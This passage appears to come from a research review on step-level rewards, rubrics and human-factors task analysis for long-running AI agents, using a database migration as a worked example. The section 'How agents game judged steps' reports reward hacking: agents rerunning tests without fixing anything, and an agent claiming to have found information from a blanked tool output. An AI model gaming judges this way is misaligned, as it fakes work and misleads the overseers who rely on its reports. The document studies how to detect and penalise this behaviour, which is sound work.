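| Reward model | WebShop | TextCraft | School mathematics |
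|---|---|---|---|
| None, after learning from demonstrations | 46.0% | 29.8% | not reported |
| Outcome reward model | 57.0% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Process model, promise only | 54.5% | 44.3% | 71.2% |
| AgentPRM | 76.0% | 56.7% | 73.4% |

AgentPRM's advantage is large on the two agent tasks and tiny in mathematics, though each agent task had only about 100 test cases. The difference fits the argument that agents' steps need a different kind of score.

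Widening a search can also lower success if the reward model guiding it is weak. With an even smaller agent on WebShop, widening the search from two partial runs to eight reduced success from 19.5% to 8.0% when an outcome reward model guided it. Xi and colleagues suggest that the wider search may have found runs that the outcome reward model wrongly rated highly. With AgentPRM as the guide, the same widening raised success from 30.5% to 62.5%.

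Reinforcement learning was also more stable with AgentPRM's scores as rewards than with the other reward models' scores. But both of AgentPRM's scores are forecasts of the final result, so, like rollout values, they would give almost no credit for checking a database copy that is usually sound.

### Web-Shepherd: judging against a checklist

Web-Shepherd compares each action with a written list. The model first turns the user's instruction into a checklist, usually of three to five subgoals. After a proposed action, it writes feedback and estimates the probability that each item is done ("yes"), under way ("in progress") or neither ("no"). The score is:

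score = average over all items of [P(yes) + 0.5 × P(in progress)]

Suppose a checklist has four items. The first is certainly done, the second is certainly in progress and the agent has not started the others. The score is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or 0.375.

For the training data, trained annotators wrote instructions and demonstrated the tasks, ten reviewers checked their work, and GPT-4o wrote a checklist for each demonstration. For examples of bad steps, the researchers collected actions that various models proposed but the annotator had not taken. Some of these were probably fine, because a step can have more than one reasonable action, such as typing a camera's name into a search box or clicking on the box first. The researchers used a set of rules to remove such cases where they could.

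Kim and colleagues tested the model on WebArena-Lite, the benchmark that MiRA also used. At each step, the agent proposed five actions and carried out the one with the highest score.

| Judge | Success with GPT-4o-mini as the agent | Success with GPT-4o as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, without a checklist | 15.8% | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
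| Web-Shepherd (8 billion parameters) | 34.5% | 39.4% |

Using a poor judge gave worse results than using none. The checklist made GPT-4o-mini a much better judge, but the stronger agent still did worse with its judgments than without them. In a separate test, judges had to rank the annotator's action above four others. A checklist improved GPT-4o's rankings in all eight settings and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B's in seven.

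The researchers identified three common errors. Web-Shepherd sometimes gave a low score to an action whose benefit came one step later, such as scrolling down to the needed information. Its scores sometimes didn't account for what earlier actions had already done, which made the agent repeat those actions. Some checklists also included features that the website didn't have, such as a filter, which someone who knew the site would not have listed. Kim and colleagues left the use of these scores as training rewards to future work.

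### A step rubric from the database interview

Both systems learn what a good step looks like from runs or demonstrations. Neither would learn to flag a clean report that arrives in two minutes unless its training data contained such a case. Cognitive task analysis could supply this knowledge directly. The rubric below turns the four criteria from Maria's interview into instructions for a judge. For each step, it lists what to look at (the cue), what decides the judgment (the threshold) and when the agent must stop (the stop condition).

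| Step | Cue | Threshold | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the comparison | The database addresses in the program's settings | One address is the old database and the other is the new one | If they are the same, discard the report |
| Test the program | A record that the agent changed in a spare copy | The program reports that record and no others | If it misses the record, don't rely on the program |
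| Respond to differences | The rows that differ in this comparison and the last | The same rows differ twice | Don't copy again without evidence of the cause. If the agent can't find one, call an engineer |
| Accept the report | The tables and columns in the report and in the old database | The report covers all of them, or a person has approved each exception | If anything else is missing, don't switch the application over |

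Under the third row, the same command can receive opposite verdicts depending on the previous report, so the judge needs to see that report as well as the latest command.

A program can test the first, second and fourth rows. The third needs a person or a language model to judge whether the agent has found the cause, so it is the easiest to pass with a plausible but wrong explanation.

The judge could still use running time, the cue that alerted Maria, to decide when to examine the settings. Running time shouldn't affect the reward directly, because the agent could simply add a delay.

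Nobody appears to have trained an agent with a rubric from this kind of interview, so its value is untested.

### Expert interviews as material for agents

Two recent projects do turn experts' knowledge into material for language models. In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) cite the critical decision method as a forerunner, but they want natural accounts of reasoning for training rather than formal rules. They pair an expert with an interviewer who knows enough to follow the conversation but not enough to share the expert's assumptions. The interviewer asks about gaps in the expert's reasoning and what would change if an unstated assumption were false. An hour of conversation yields 10 to 20 training examples.

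Zou and Xu tested the method on fiction writing, with themselves as the pair. Three language models rated 20 accounts from the conversations and 20 that the same expert had written alone. The accounts from conversations scored 4.80 for naturalness and the written ones 1.30, which is unsurprising because people tidy up their reasoning when they write. The differences in completeness and in the number of "what if" considerations were not statistically significant, and the written accounts contained more information for their length. The test did not measure the quality of a model trained on the text. A developer creating a rubric might use conversation to discover the criteria and then ask the expert to write them down concisely.

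*KUPAS MASTER* (2026) describes a commercial platform that is closer to a rubric. It combines interviews with work records and cites the critical decision method. Each case has fields for the context, cues, judgement, action, boundaries, outcome, thresholds and conditions for stopping. The platform turns a phrase such as "slightly hot" into a temperature range only if measurements or a reviewed definition support it. Developers writing a rubric should do the same, because an invented threshold looks as authoritative as a measured one.

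The evaluation used material from 20 practitioners, including a mediator of workplace injury disputes. Three versions of an agent answered 177 questions. The base model scored 70.63, the same model with access to the raw documents scored 79.75, and the version with the structured experience scored 89.58.

These figures come from the company's evaluation of its own product, and the platform itself reported the scores. The third agent also had ready-made procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interviews. The agent used the experience as information while it worked, not as a reward. The result suggests that organising expertise by cue, condition and action makes it easier for a model to use, but it doesn't show that a judge given the same material would score steps correctly.

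### How agents game judged steps

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes process reward models as harder to exploit than outcome models. It also attributes to them the guarantee from potential-based shaping that extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. But that guarantee doesn't cover a judge that gives a point for each diligent-looking step. An agent can earn more by adding such steps, much like the agent that collects a bonus for every copy.

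Judges introduce their own weaknesses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploiting a judge's blind spots from tampering with the tests, tools or logs it relies on. A simpler trick is to imitate good work. Wang, Friedland and colleagues found that when a judge looked for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, an agent could satisfy it by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

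A research agent can do something similar by searching for sources and then ignoring them. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking. They gave an existing agent, DeepResearcher, more tools and retrained it with rewards for correct format and correct answers. The retrained agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser, which let it read the pages it found.

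Heavy use of one tool doesn't prove that an agent ignores the results. To test this more directly, Ma and colleagues replaced a tool's output with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and continued with the task. The researchers say they saw this consistently, but give one example and no rate.

### Penalties for empty steps

Lean4AgenticRL combines three rewards for agents that repair software or carry out other tasks by typing commands. The agent first writes a plan for the problem. Other language models translate the plan into stages with conditions for entering and leaving them, written in Lean 4, a language for checking proofs. Code tests some of the conditions, and a language model judges the rest. The step's basic reward depends on the outcome and on whether its stage met its conditions:

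| | Stage passes | Stage fails |
|---|---|---|
| Run succeeds | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Run fails | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 | −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 |

A failed run that passes every stage still earns less per step than a successful run that passes none, unless the successful run contains empty steps. Six fixed rules, which code can check without a language model, identify these:

- running the same command three times in a row
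- running a command that does nothing or only waits
- printing fixed text
- running a script that only prints fixed text
- taking no action, except in the final step
- repeating a command within a stage when nothing has changed

An empty step's reward falls to −1, or stays at −1.2 if it was already that low. The rules never add reward, so an agent can't increase its reward by taking extra steps that obey them. The stage rewards and penalties apply only when all the runs in a training group fail or at least 75% succeed. In other groups, only the outcome counts, because the mix of results already gives the agent something to learn from.

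The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model with and without the penalties and tested it on 500 software problems from SWE-Bench-Verified. The model solved 44.0% of them before training, 49.4% after training without the penalties, and 56.0% after training with them. Training without the penalties also made it repeat commands 66.8% more often than before, while the model trained with them almost never repeated commands. The 6.6-point gap comes from one short experiment (30 training steps), so its size is uncertain, but the drop in repetition is what the penalties were meant to produce.

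These rules would not suit every task. For example, while a large database is copying, a careful agent waits and counts the rows more than once, which breaks at least two of the rules. The hierarchical task analysis could help the developer identify exceptions. If its plan includes checking the free disk space during copying, the developer knows to exempt the commands that do this.

### Testing whether the agent used the evidence

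Fixed rules can't detect when an agent runs a sensible search and then ignores the results. Proof-of-Use detects this by changing the evidence. After each search, the agent has to state whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it used by number. It gains 1 for a valid, consistent citation and loses 1 otherwise.

The agent could still cite results it hadn't used, so the method also replaces some of the cited text with irrelevant text and measures how the probability of answering "helpful" changes:

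evidence reward = probability with the real text − probability with the irrelevant text

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the reward is 0.7. If it stays at 0.9, the agent was not relying on the text and the reward is 0. When the agent has called the results unhelpful, the method inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in the probability instead. Maria tests the comparison program in the same way, by changing the input and checking whether the output changes.

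A third reward depends on whether the cited evidence supports the final answer. As training goes on, it depends less on this and more on whether the answer is correct. Across seven sets of questions, the resulting agent scored an average of 7.2 points higher than DeepResearcher with the same tools when a language model judged the answers, and 4.6 points higher on word overlap with the reference answers. On one set of medical questions, adding a useless tool lowered DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8 and the new agent's from 45.6 to 43.9.

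Some of the advantage may come from the new agent's initial training on examples written by GPT-5. But training on those examples alone gave much worse results, so the rewards also contributed.

Ma and colleagues tested only tools that retrieve information. A developer could apply the same idea to the migration by giving the agent a comparison report that lists differences in three tables. If the agent still switches the application over, it isn't reading the report. This test should run on a practice database, because an agent that fails will go on to delete the original.

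### Rewarding steps only when the result is right

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a model to judge which of two long answers is better, using search tools to check the facts. The model earns 1 for the right verdict and up to 0.5 for choosing suitable tools, but the second part counts only if the verdict is right:

| Behavior | Ordinary sum | OpenReward's rule |
|---|---|---|
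| Suitable tools, right verdict | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| No tools, right verdict | 1 | 1 |
| Suitable tools, wrong verdict | 0.5 | 0 |

With the ordinary sum, the model searched far too much, probably because it earned reward for searching even when its verdict was wrong. With no reward for tool use, it guessed more and did worse. OpenReward's rule avoided both problems. Doubling the weight of the tool reward made no significant difference, so the rule's condition seems to matter more than the size of the reward.

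The rule has two drawbacks for long tasks. It ignores good steps in failed runs, and early in training nearly every run may fail. It also doesn't catch faked work in successful runs. If the copy happens to be sound, an agent that fakes the check still gets the right result and full credit for its steps.

For the migration, a developer could apply the rule only to steps that a language model judges, such as explaining why the same rows keep failing. Milestones that a program can test, such as a backup that restores correctly, could still earn stage rewards in failed runs. The agent should lose reward for accepting a report that compares a database with itself, even if the copy is sound.

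## Checking milestones during long tasks

Milestones are also useful outside training, when developers evaluate an agent or a company gives it real work. The same milestone test can be used in all three settings, but its errors have different consequences in each.

| Use | Example from the migration | Most costly mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Score partial completion | An agent that stops after a successful copy gets 2 out of 5 | A bias for or against one agent, since random mistakes tend to average out over many runs |
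| Stop a run that has gone wrong | The agent stops and calls an engineer after three failed comparisons | Stopping a run that would have succeeded, or letting a hopeless one continue |
| Require approval before an irreversible step | The agent can't delete the old database until someone confirms that the new one is complete | Approving a faulty copy, because the loss may be permanent |

A test can therefore be accurate enough for scoring but not for approving a deletion.

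### How the researchers built OSWorld-Pro

*OSWorld-Pro* provides detailed evidence on how well people and language models judge milestones. It contains 305 computer tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task. One task is to prepare a quarterly business review, and its 13 subgoals include adding totals to a spreadsheet and putting a chart from it into a presentation. Of the 305 tasks, 117 involve less common applications, 109 require at least four applications, and 79 run on versions of Linux that agents rarely see.

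The researchers prompted a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to draft subgoals that each had one objective, involved one application, and could only be completed or not completed. People then corrected the lists. The subgoals could not overlap, and together they had to cover the whole goal. HTA has the same two requirements, although the researchers took their ideas from step-by-step tests in mathematics and from scoring rubrics. Unlike an HTA, each list has a single fixed order and no plans for repeating a stage.

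Annotators then labeled every step of recorded runs, which averaged 55 steps. For each step, they answered four questions in order: which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress toward it, and whether the step completed it. For example, clicking "New Slide" makes progress toward "create a slide at the end", but completes it only if the new slide is at the end.

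Under the annotation rules, checking earlier work usually doesn't count as progress unless it reveals a problem. An agent that compared the two databases and found no differences would get no credit if the comparison were an extra precaution after copying. But in the HTA table, the comparison is a separate goal, so a valid report completes a subgoal.

The work took more than 5,000 hours, and annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. A reviewer labeled the same run without seeing the annotator's answers, and the two sets of labels were compared. If the reviewer disagreed on more than 5% of the steps, the annotator had to revise the work.

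### Reached states are easier to judge than progress

The researchers tested language models as judges by giving them the list of subgoals and the whole run, including every screenshot. The table compares two of these judges with the human reviewers. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between the annotators and reviewers, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. The other columns show macro-F1 out of 100, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, so a judge can't score well by always choosing the more common answer.

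| Question | Human agreement (kappa) | Human reviewers | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |

GPT-5.6-Sol, the best judge overall, came close to the human reviewers on completion but was much worse on progress and feasibility. Luna, a smaller model, cost about $15 for the full evaluation instead of $250. It did almost as well as Sol on completion but far worse on progress.

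One interpretation is that a judge can more easily recognise a state the agent has reached than decide whether a step brings that state closer. For example, a judge can simply check whether a file has the right name. But the researchers point out that if a programmer adds a feature and introduces a bug, two sensible people can disagree about whether that was progress. This fits HTA's requirement for observable feedback that shows when a goal has been met. However, the study didn't set out to test HTA, and it measured agreement on the labels, not whether two people would divide a task into the same subgoals.

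The scoring method may also exaggerate the contrast. It counts a judge's answer about completion only if the judge was right about progress, which removes some of the hardest steps. Steps that make no progress can't complete a subgoal, so many of the remaining answers are easy. A fairer measure is how often the judge correctly decided, over a whole run, whether the agent had completed each subgoal. Sol was right for 94.1% of subgoals and the human reviewers for 95.6%. The researchers give no equivalent figure for progress.

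A later step can also undo a completed subgoal, as happened in some runs in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0. The whole-run measure still counts the subgoal as complete because it requires only one step with that label. Before an irreversible step, a supervisor should therefore repeat the important tests instead of relying on a record that they once passed.

### What partial scores reveal

The researchers used Sol to score 14 agents. These are the results for five of them, leaving out subgoals that people had judged infeasible:

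| Agent | Tasks with every subgoal completed | Subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 78.2% |
| Minimax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 finished more tasks than GPT-5.6-Sol but completed fewer subgoals. If the failed tasks had a typical number of subgoals, Opus left about 60% of the subgoals in its failed tasks incomplete, and Sol left about 27%. A company whose staff finish the agent's failed tasks might prefer Sol, even though it fails slightly more often.

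However, Sol was judging its own runs. It ranked itself below four Claude models on finished tasks, which reassured the researchers. But the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places on subgoals completed, so this comparison would be worth repeating with a judge from another company.

According to the OSWorld-Pro paper, ChainWorld (2026) joins several existing OSWorld tasks into a longer one. Each original task serves as a checkpoint, but the tasks are only loosely connected, so an early failure may not affect later work. The WebArena-Lite audit described earlier uses verified subgoals to score agents. None of these evaluations appears to choose its checkpoints by how much harm a mistake would do, though that harm matters more in real work than in a benchmark.

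### When to stop a run

Agents can waste many steps on subgoals they will never complete. In the annotated runs, agents spent an average of 6.2 steps on each subgoal they completed and 18.8 on each infeasible subgoal they attempted. On infeasible subgoals, Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.5 steps, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 39.8 and Minimax M3 averaged 80.7.

A language model would be an unreliable judge of when to give up. Human annotators labeled the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of steps, but Sol did so in only 5.1%. Sol's rate was closer to the annotators' without reasoning, at 9.7%. These judges saw the complete run, so a judge that has to decide during the run may do worse because it can't see what happens next.

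A limit on the number of steps per subgoal is simpler, but it can stop runs that would have succeeded. In one run, Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions but completed every subgoal. A supervisor could reduce this risk by pausing the agent for review at the limit instead of ending the run. The limit should also depend on the operation, because copying a large database can take hours even when nothing is wrong.

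The HTA's plan provides clearer reasons to stop, such as a third failed comparison. Its rules depend on test results, so nobody has to predict whether the agent will eventually succeed.

### Predicting errors with SHERPA

A developer needs to know how a task could fail to decide where to put checks. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US nuclear regulator, reduce risk to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. HTA's p × c rule combines likelihood and consequences. SHERPA, the error-prediction method mentioned earlier, starts with what can go wrong.

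The analyst takes each operation at the lowest level of an HTA, classifies it as one of five types, and considers the errors that SHERPA lists for that type:

| Type of operation | Main errors to consider | Example from the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Omitted, incomplete, mistimed, wrong action, wrong object, too much or too little | The agent deletes the new database instead of the old one |
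| Check | Omitted, incomplete, mistimed, wrong check, wrong object | The program compares the old database with itself |
| Retrieval | Information missing, wrong or incomplete | The agent uses an outdated list of tables |
| Communication | Information missing, wrong or incomplete | The agent reports a working backup that it never tested |
| Selection | Omitted or wrong choice | The agent picks last month's backup file |

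For each believable error, the analyst records the consequence, any later step that would allow recovery, the probability, the seriousness and possible remedies. The recovery entry is especially useful for deciding where to place checks. The comparison should reveal any records missing from the copy, but if the program compares the old database with itself, no later step is designed to reveal the mistake before the deletion makes it permanent.

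Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft (2022), in *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, applied SHERPA to pharmacists' work. They observed three pharmacies for 12 hours, built an HTA, and worked through it with seven pharmacists. The group identified 88 possible errors. The most common type was an omitted check, with 19 cases. Some of these could be caught later. For example, if nobody confirms that all the prescriptions belong to one patient, a check of the bag label may catch the mistake. The analysis listed no later recovery step for failing to check a medicine's name, an error that could lead to the patient getting the wrong medicine.

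The pharmacists suggested 35 remedies, but the researchers classified only five as strong. Their scale ranks remedies higher the less they depend on people's behavior, so a poster reminding staff to check would rank below a device that prevents the mistake.

Stanton and Baber's *Error by design* provides some evidence that SHERPA's predictions are useful. Students predicted the errors people would make when buying chocolate from a vending machine, and the study compared these predictions with nine types of error seen in 75 real purchases. The 36 students who used SHERPA correctly predicted more errors than the 36 who had only general training on human error. The SHERPA group also received a finished HTA and an extra hour of training, so the study doesn't show how much each part helped.

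A third group used TAFEI, which combines an HTA with a diagram of the machine's states. People using SHERPA predicted more of the errors that occurred than people using TAFEI, but also more that never occurred. A developer who added a check for every error on a SHERPA list would probably add too many, so they would still need to estimate how likely and how serious each error is.

### Estimating how often people miss errors

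SHERPA's probability ratings are often too vague to multiply by the loss an error would cause. In *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting*, a "high" probability means that an error is "known to happen frequently". *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression*, a study of hand surgery, uses numbers instead. A low probability is less than 1 in 1,000, and a very high one is more than 1 in 50. On this scale, the 10% chance of a faulty copy invented for the migration example is very high.

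THERP (technique for human error-rate prediction) provides more specific estimates. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) estimated that a worker using a short written procedure omits a given item 3 times in 1,000, or once in 1,000 if the worker ticks off each item properly. But they estimated that workers misuse such checklists half the time, by looking at several items and then ticking them all. Some reviewers thought misuse was even more common.

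Swain and Guttmann's estimates for supervisors should concern anyone who approves an agent's work. They estimate that a worker given a single spoken instruction fails to carry it out about once in 1,000 times. In 90% of those failures, the supervisor wrongly believes the work was done. Supervisors seldom check because workers almost always follow such instructions. The chance of an undetected failure is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, which rounds to 0.001, so Swain and Guttmann give the supervisor no credit for catching the error.

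These figures came partly from expert judgement and describe people in nuclear plants in the 1970s. They are a poor guide to an AI agent's error rate, which a developer can measure. But the person approving the deletion could easily become complacent in the same way, especially if the agent's last 50 migrations went well.

### What a hold before deletion is worth

A hold is a point where the agent must wait for approval. In the migration, the natural place for a hold is just before operation 5, "delete the old database". By then the evidence about the copy is available, and the company can still easily correct a mistake.

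We can use the invented numbers from the p × c table to estimate how much work the hold could save. The probability that a copy is faulty and still passes the agent's check is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the probability that the agent deletes the new database or the backup too is 0.01, so the probability of a serious problem is about 0.015. If each serious problem takes up 500 hours of work, the expected loss without a hold is 0.015 × 500 = 7.5 hours per migration.

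Suppose the reviewer spends half an hour on each migration. The reviewer also wrongly stops 5% of sound migrations, and sorting out each false alarm takes two hours, which adds about 0.1 hours on average. Fixing a problem that the reviewer catches takes five hours. If m is the share of problems the reviewer misses, then

expected cost with the hold = 0.6 + 0.015 × [500m + 5(1 − m)]

| Hold | Expected cost per migration |
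|---|---|
| None | 7.5 hours |
| Misses no problems | 0.7 hours |
| Misses 10% | 1.4 hours |
| Misses 50% | 4.4 hours |
| Misses 90%, like THERP's supervisor | 7.4 hours |

A reviewer saves the company about three hours per migration even if they miss half the problems, but almost nothing if they just trust the agent's report.

A language-model judge is hard to place in this table. Sol judged 94.1% of OSWorld-Pro's subgoals correctly, but it may have missed more than 5.9% of the failures. Agents completed 65.3% of the subgoals and never attempted another 23.1%, and both groups may have been easy to judge. Only 11.5% were attempted but not completed. If all of Sol's mistakes were among these failed attempts, it would have missed about half of them (5.9 ÷ 11.5). The true figure could be much lower, but a developer should measure it by giving the judge migrations with deliberate faults.

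The miss rate also depends on what the reviewer looks at. If the agent compared the old database with itself, someone who reads only the agent's report will miss the error. THERP accounts for this kind of dependence between tasks with five levels, from zero to complete. To keep the dependence low, the company should run its own comparison, restore the backup again, and give the reviewer a list of exactly what the command will delete. In Grigorev's accident, such a list could have revealed that the agent was about to destroy the course platform's database.

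The hold should also be impossible to skip. Stanton and Baber recount that pilots in the 1940s sometimes retracted the landing gear instead of the flaps after landing, because the two switches were identical and side by side. Chapanis, whose work on sources of error influenced HTA, proposed separating the switches and making them look different, or disabling the landing-gear switch after landing. Similarly, the company can withhold permission to delete the old database until the hold has passed. An instruction to wait for approval is weaker because the agent might ignore it.

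Adding the same hold everywhere would waste time. The p × c values for the backup, copy and switch are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 hours, so even a perfect reviewer would save less than the 0.6 hours each hold takes. Automatic tests are enough for these operations if the tests take almost no time to run.

The company could also reduce the harm a failure would cause, though not its probability, by disconnecting the old database and keeping it for a month. It could then recover quickly from any problem that customers or staff notice in that time. The company would have to pay for the extra storage and protect the old data for longer, and it would still need a hold before the final deletion.

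## When a human breakdown of the task does not suit the agent

Maria knows where people go wrong in a database migration, but an agent may go wrong somewhere else, or reach the goal by a route no administrator would take. Stages and criteria drawn from human work are useful for an agent only if they still apply in those cases.

### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have used an HTA or a CTA to write rewards, rubrics or checks for a learning agent and compared them with ones written another way. *KUPAS MASTER* comes closest, but its agent used the interview material as information, not as a reward. *Collaboration Through Shared Understanding*, a chapter by Acklin and three colleagues in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), proposes that AI systems use both methods to represent a workflow and tell users when they lack specialist knowledge. *Towards a criteria-based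 approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) used applied cognitive task analysis to decide how people and AI should share a task.

*Learn Task First or Learn Human Partner First* (2020) is closer in form to an HTA, though it lacks the plans. It rewards a robot by summing terms for its subtasks, level by level, through a tree.

One comparison suggests that experts should watch the agent as well as describe their own work. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested three kinds of rubric for open-ended tasks. A language model wrote the first from the task instruction, people wrote the second from a description of the task, and a system derived the third from people's exchanges with an agent while working together. The researchers checked which failures each rubric caught in the agent's unaided first attempts. The rubric derived from exchanges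 caught about as many overlooked problems as the human-written one on writing tasks, and substantially more on data visualisation. That rubric may have had an advantage because it came from people correcting the same agent's work.

An analyst could use this idea by showing Maria recordings of an agent's failed migrations and asking what she would have noticed. Her answers would still need testing. *Transect* (2026), a package for analyzing long agent runs, warns that expert review can inform a rubric but doesn't show that the rubric describes agents accurately. It advises users to write a rubric from one set of runs and test it on another.

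### Breakdowns drafted by a language model

There also appears to be no published comparison of an HTA drafted by a language model with one drafted by experts. The nearest evidence comes from safety analysis. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had Claude Opus 4.1 analyze the risk of human error after a pipe rupture in a nuclear plant's steam generator, and two experts in this kind of analysis reviewed the result. The model's output showed considerable knowledge of the plant and its procedures but left out the formal task analysis. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini produced with two other safety methods. Newer models may do better.

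Language models make fewer serious mistakes when they have a record of what experts said. For *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on designing software specifications, language models extracted 1,709 scoring criteria from experts' written discussions. Researchers then changed or removed 412 (24%). They revised 195, split 96, merged 46 and dropped 75, so most of the corrections changed how the criteria were worded or divided.

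Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, compared whole task breakdowns for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. Experts had already marked the essential points in each task, and the researchers turned these into reference plans with a model's help. A small model, gpt-5-nano, then wrote its own plans both in ordinary text and in PDDL, a planning language that gives each step preconditions and effects, much like the input and feedback in an HTA.

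| | Ordinary text | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Human subgoals matched exactly | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human subgoals split into several steps | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human subgoals partly covered | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Human subgoals missing | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Model's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 15.4% |
| Average number of subgoals (human plans: 3.0) | 5.5 | 4.4 |

The model rarely missed a subgoal but often divided the task too finely or added steps. PDDL reduced both problems, which suggests that a developer who wants a draft HTA should ask for the full table, with inputs and tests, instead of a list of steps. But anyone who shops online could write most of these plans, so the results don't show whether a model would include a test of the comparison program, as Maria did.

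### Valid routes that the analysis omits

Experts describe the routes they know, but an agent may succeed by a different one. MiRA's agents, for example, often succeeded without completing every listed subgoal. Rewarding the listed subgoals can then push the agent back to the usual route.

Aghzal and colleagues saw a similar difference when their agent could revise its plan after trying the website. The revised plans matched the human ones less well. With PDDL, exact matches fell from 67.7% to 59.0%, and missing subgoals rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Yet the agent completed a much larger share of the revised subgoals and succeeded at more tasks. The agent may have already completed some of the missing subgoals, since a revised plan can start from the current page. The rest of the difference suggests that a plan made after exploring suits the agent better than one that looks right in advance.

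HTA partly addresses this problem because it tests results and lets the agent choose its actions. A plan can also list alternatives, but a subgoal can still assume a particular way of doing the task. For example, the migration's HTA starts by blocking changes to the old records, which rules out copying each change as it happens.

Reviewers can look for this problem directly. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, had 71 experts from eight professional fields review its tasks and scoring criteria and asked them, among other things, whether the criteria allowed valid alternative solutions. The experts made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, about one for every eight criteria they reviewed. For the migration, a developer could collect successful practice runs that missed a subgoal and ask administrators whether each omission was a legitimate shortcut or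 only worked by luck.

### Failure probabilities that change with the agent

Under the p × c rule, an analyst subdivides the operations with the highest expected cost of failure. People and agents fail at different points, and so do different agents. Given the same human-written plans, gpt-5-nano completed 36.4% of Aghzal and colleagues' tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. Claude followed the fewest invented links but repeated failed actions the most. Gemini wasted the most actions, and 41.2% of its actions changed nothing on the page.

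Suppose the company in the migration example replaces its agent. The new agent writes a faster copying program that makes more mistakes, but the agent compares every row when it checks the copy. The threshold is still 1 hour, and the numbers are again invented.

| Operation | c (hours) | Old agent: p | p × c | New agent: p | p × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 5 | 0.10 | 0.5 (stop) | 0.30 | 1.5 (divide) |
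| Check | 500 | 0.05 | 25 (divide) | 0.001 | 0.5 (stop) |
| Delete | 500 | 0.01 | 5 (divide) | 0.01 | 5 (divide) |

An analysis made for the old agent now gives detailed attention to the check and very little to the copy.

Parts of the analysis still apply when the model changes, though. The costs depend on the company and its plan, so they stay mostly the same. Criteria that describe a sound result also remain valid longer than the divisions of the task. For example, a report that compares a database with itself is worthless whichever agent wrote it. The developer mainly has to measure p again. *KUPAS MASTER* recommends running the same fixed tasks after every change of model, with everything else held constant.

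Removing a division takes much more evidence than adding one. If the new agent is tested on 200 deliberately damaged copies and catches them all, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3 ÷ 200, or 0.015. At that limit, p × c is still 7.5 hours. The developer would need about 1,500 damaged copies without a miss to show that p is below 0.002, where the check no longer needs dividing. After an upgrade, it therefore usually takes less work to keep the old checks and add new ones where the new agent fails.

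### Good plans and poor execution

A better breakdown won't help much if the agent can't carry out the steps. To remove planning mistakes, Aghzal and colleagues gave gpt-5-nano the human-written plans, but it still completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of them. They concluded that execution was the main bottleneck. Of all the agent's actions, 34.2% changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go directly to a web address led to pages that didn't exist.

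Changing how the agent specified its actions greatly reduced invalid ones, an improvement no task analysis would have produced. When the model had to write out each action in full, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it chose from a numbered list. With the list, however, it tended to choose arbitrarily when unsure.

Dividing subgoals further sometimes helped. When the model's plan split a subgoal that the agent couldn't carry out, the smaller steps worked in 68% of cases with ordinary text and 73% with PDDL. But splitting a subgoal that was already compact could make it harder to carry out. This supports HTA's advice to divide a subgoal only when there is a reason to.

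The models in this study were small and cheap, and read the pages as text. Stronger agents in OSWorld-Pro completed up to 93% of their subgoals, though on different tasks, so execution probably limits them less. The same small model also judged whether each subgoal was complete.

More importantly, the study tested the human plans as instructions, not as rewards. An agent that cannot yet follow a plan can still learn from a reward for each part it completes, as MiRA's agents did. Testing each stage also shows where an agent fails, which is how Aghzal and colleagues found the problem.

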